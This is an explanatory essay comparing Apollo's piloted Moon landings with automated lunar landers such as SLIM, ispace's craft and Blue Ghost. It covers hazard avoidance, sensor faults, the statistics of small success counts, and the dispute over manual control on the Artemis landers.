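Without a commander to look for hazards, a lander has to measure the surface as it approaches. A laser scanner measures heights directly, while software can infer them from the shadows and textures in camera images. The software tests each possible position of the legs for slope and roughness, rules out places the craft cannot reach with its remaining propellant, and passes the best remaining site to guidance as a new target. On Apollo, the commander redesignated the target with the hand controller. Firefly Aerospace, a Texas company, reported that its Blue Ghost lander made two such hazard-avoidance manoeuvres in March 2025 before landing upright within 100 metres (330 feet) of its target.

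A lander without a crew has the same trade-off between range and detail that the Apollo commander had. Its sensors also have to finish measuring the surface before the exhaust raises dust. After that, the lander may have to rely on measurements from a few seconds earlier.

One advantage of software over a crew is that it can keep a height map of ground that has passed out of view. With a detailed enough map, guidance software could have steered away from the crater that Scott could not see.

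### Faults and aborts

Some of Apollo's decisions about faults would be easy to program into a computer. The decision on the 1202 alarm already followed a written rule, and a computer could also have reset Apollo 14's landing radar by cutting its power. Engineers had to invent the workaround for that flight's abort switch because nobody had planned for the fault. However, they did this while the craft was still in orbit, and controllers can do the same for an uncrewed lander.

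Disagreement between sensors is a harder case. On Apollo, people decided whether to trust the radar's altitude. In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace left that judgement to software on its first lander. According to ispace, the measured altitude jumped when the craft crossed the edge of a crater, where the ground drops about 3 km (9,800 feet). The software treated the correct reading as a sensor fault and rejected it. The lander then slowed as if it had reached the surface while it was still about 5 km (16,400 feet) up, ran out of propellant and fell.

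Apollo's rules might also have rejected a difference that large, but the crew would then have gone back to orbit. Most robotic landers have no second stage to take them back, so if they reject the radar data, they have to keep descending on an unconfirmed estimate. Kelso (2026), in *Landing is only the beginning*, argues for designing landers for sensor failures as well as for normal performance. Kelso is a former Shuttle flight director who later managed the development of a commercial lunar lander.

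A stored rule can also make the craft continue its descent after a fault. SLIM lost most of the thrust from one of its two main engines about 50 metres up. JAXA reported that the software identified the problem and continued the descent on the other engine, while the craft drifted sideways. SLIM touched down gently about 55 metres (180 feet) from its target, but in the wrong attitude, and came to rest on its nose. An Apollo commander at that height could have aborted the landing by dropping the lower stage and flying the upper stage back to orbit.

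### What makes a comparison fair

Shepard landed within 60 feet (18 m) of his planned spot and SLIM within 180 feet (55 m) of its target, but these distances don't show that Apollo had better guidance, because Shepard steered by hand for two minutes and SLIM had an engine failure. A comparison of guidance alone would use SLIM's error before the failure, 33 feet (10 m), and the point to which the computer was taking an Apollo craft before the commander intervened. On Apollo 16 that point was about 2,370 feet (720 m) from the centre of the landing ellipse. A comparison of whole systems would use the touchdown points, but it should not count a deliberate move away from the target, such as Conrad's to protect Surveyor, as an error.

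Any comparison of the terrain that landers faced also has to account for the maps available to them. Apollo 15's stored terrain model, according to Ragsdale, was a table of ground heights at ten distances from the site. Since Apollo, NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed much of the Moon at roughly half a metre (1.6 feet) per pixel, so planners can now rule out many hazards that Young had to find himself. When a modern lander avoids a crater, its success may be partly due to better maps prepared before launch, not only to its sensors.

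With the Sun 5.1 degrees above the horizon, as on Apollo 12, a rock 1 metre (3.3 feet) high casts a shadow about 11 metres (37 feet) long, which helps a pilot to spot it. At the Moon's poles the Sun never rises more than about 1.5 degrees. At that angle the same rock's shadow is 38 metres (125 feet) long and can hide other rocks. These shadows hamper cameras much as they hamper eyes. Laser sensors supply their own light, so polar lighting affects them less.

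Propellant reserves are best compared as hovering time or change in velocity, because a kilogram of propellant keeps a small craft hovering longer than a large one. Each second of hovering over the Moon takes 1.62 m/s (5.3 feet per second) of velocity change, whatever the craft's mass, so Armstrong's 45 seconds equaled about 73 m/s (240 feet per second). A lander with ten seconds left has much less time to search for a safe site, and if it lands on a rock, its small tank may be a bigger cause than its software.

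Finally, people on Earth can still help an uncrewed lander. Controllers can correct its position before the descent, as Houston did for Apollo, but the radio delay prevents them from flying its last few seconds. If a fault tilted the craft 20 degrees, as in the earlier example, it would be moving sideways at about 4.8 feet per second (1.5 m/s) by the time a correction arrived, even if controllers responded instantly. That is more than the lunar module's landing gear was built to take. A comparison should therefore include which decisions people on Earth made and how late they could make them.

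### What six successes can establish

All six Apollo crews that began powered descent landed safely. If every landing had the same chance *p* of failing, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of six successes would be (1 − *p*)⁶.

| Failure rate per landing | Chance of six successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 11% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 39% | 5% |

Statisticians often take as an upper limit the rate at which the observed result would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05 gives

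*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

So the count alone rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 39 per cent. This doesn't mean that the true rate was near 39 per cent, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that it was lower. It would take 59 landings without a failure to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

The assumptions are also doubtful. The software, the lander and the sites all changed between flights, and each crew learned from the ones before. The flights could also share a hidden flaw, as the first two did when their throttle software used the wrong value for the engine's lag. Engineers had better evidence than the count of successful landings, such as simulations, component tests and the margins recorded in flight. That evidence might justify a much lower estimate, but the estimate would then be based on it rather than on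 the six successes in six attempts.

The comparison also depends on where the counting starts. Eppler notes that the Surveyors flew straight in from Earth without first entering orbit, which left little chance of recovering from a serious engine problem, and thinks that Surveyors II and IV were probably lost this way. Surveyor II, however, began to tumble during a course correction, long before it was due to land. Counting from launch, five of seven Surveyors landed, compared with six of the seven Apollo missions sent to land. Counting from the start of the descent, the figures are five of six and six of six. If the two kinds of craft were equally reliable, the single failure among those twelve descents would still have fallen on a Surveyor half the time, so the totals are almost no evidence of whether having a pilot helped.

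### Manual control on the new crewed landers

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. SpaceX is building a version of Starship, and Blue Origin is building Blue Moon. NASA requires crewed craft to offer manual control in every phase of flight. In March 2026 its inspector general, the agency's internal auditor, reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether Starship would meet that requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the auditors as saying that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend". Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions on manual control.

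The auditors were partly concerned about timing. If the two sides did not agree on a solution before the critical design review, automation might become the only way to land Starship, or SpaceX might have to make expensive late changes. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement. According to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*, the audit cites the use of manual control on all the Apollo landings. Those landings were manual only in Apollo's limited sense of the word, so they do not support requiring a crew to fly without the computer.

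SpaceX has already received one such waiver, for the Crew Dragon capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. According to a news story carried by ArcaMax, Dragon has made all its station dockings autonomously, while the crew of Boeing's Starliner needed manual control to deal with a problem in flight. The auditors pointed out that SpaceX had years of experience with cargo Dragons before it flew people, which it will not have with the lunar Starship. Docking is also more forgiving than landing, because a capsule can usually back away and try again, while a lander near the surface burns propellant every second it waits.

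Blue Moon, at about 53 feet (16 m), and Starship, at 171 feet (52 m), are both taller than Apollo's lunar module, which stood 23 feet (7 m) high. Starship's crew cabin is some 115 feet (35 m) above the ground, while Armstrong's eyes were about 16 feet (4.9 m) above the lunar module's footpads. If Starship leaned 6 degrees, its cabin would be about 12 feet (3.7 m) to one side of the middle of its base, compared with less than 2 feet (0.6 m) on the lunar module. A pilot at that height would find it hard to judge by eye where the legs would land. Cameras near the legs would help, but the pilot would then depend on sensors, as the software does.

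The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, has doubts about the landing whether the crew or a computer flies it. In its February 2026 annual report, the panel called the physics of landing such a tall, narrow craft on rough, badly lit polar ground "questionable at best", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*.

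A manual option would also have to be safe for a pilot to use at short notice. The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system that never completed a landing in 135 flights. Ragsdale writes that on the third flight the system flew the craft down to about 125 feet (38 m), and that when the pilot took over there, the Shuttle went into a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which late corrections add to the swings they are meant to stop. The comparison is loose because the Shuttle was a glider, but it suggests that a crew who only watch until something goes wrong may have trouble taking over close to the ground. Apollo's commanders took over several hundred feet up and had time to adjust.

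*NASA's Human Landing System*, a 2026 presentation by Creech, the lander programme's manager, describes NASA's plan for both companies to land without a crew first. These flights will test automatic landing, but they cannot test a crew taking over from the cabin. SpacePolicyOnline reports that the test craft need not carry life support or airlocks, so they will not weigh the same as the crewed landers. By the same calculation as before, one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

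In May 2026 NASA's Office of Inspector General said that NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about manual control. The first crewed Artemis landing is now planned for Artemis IV in early 2028. In October 2026 NASA's safety panel said it would recommend that the agency re-examine its plans for that mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). The same month, CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA would not choose between the landers until testing showed which was the obvious choice. The lander was still undecided on 3 November, according to Dinner's *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (2026), so the controls for the next commander to land on the Moon were also unsettled.
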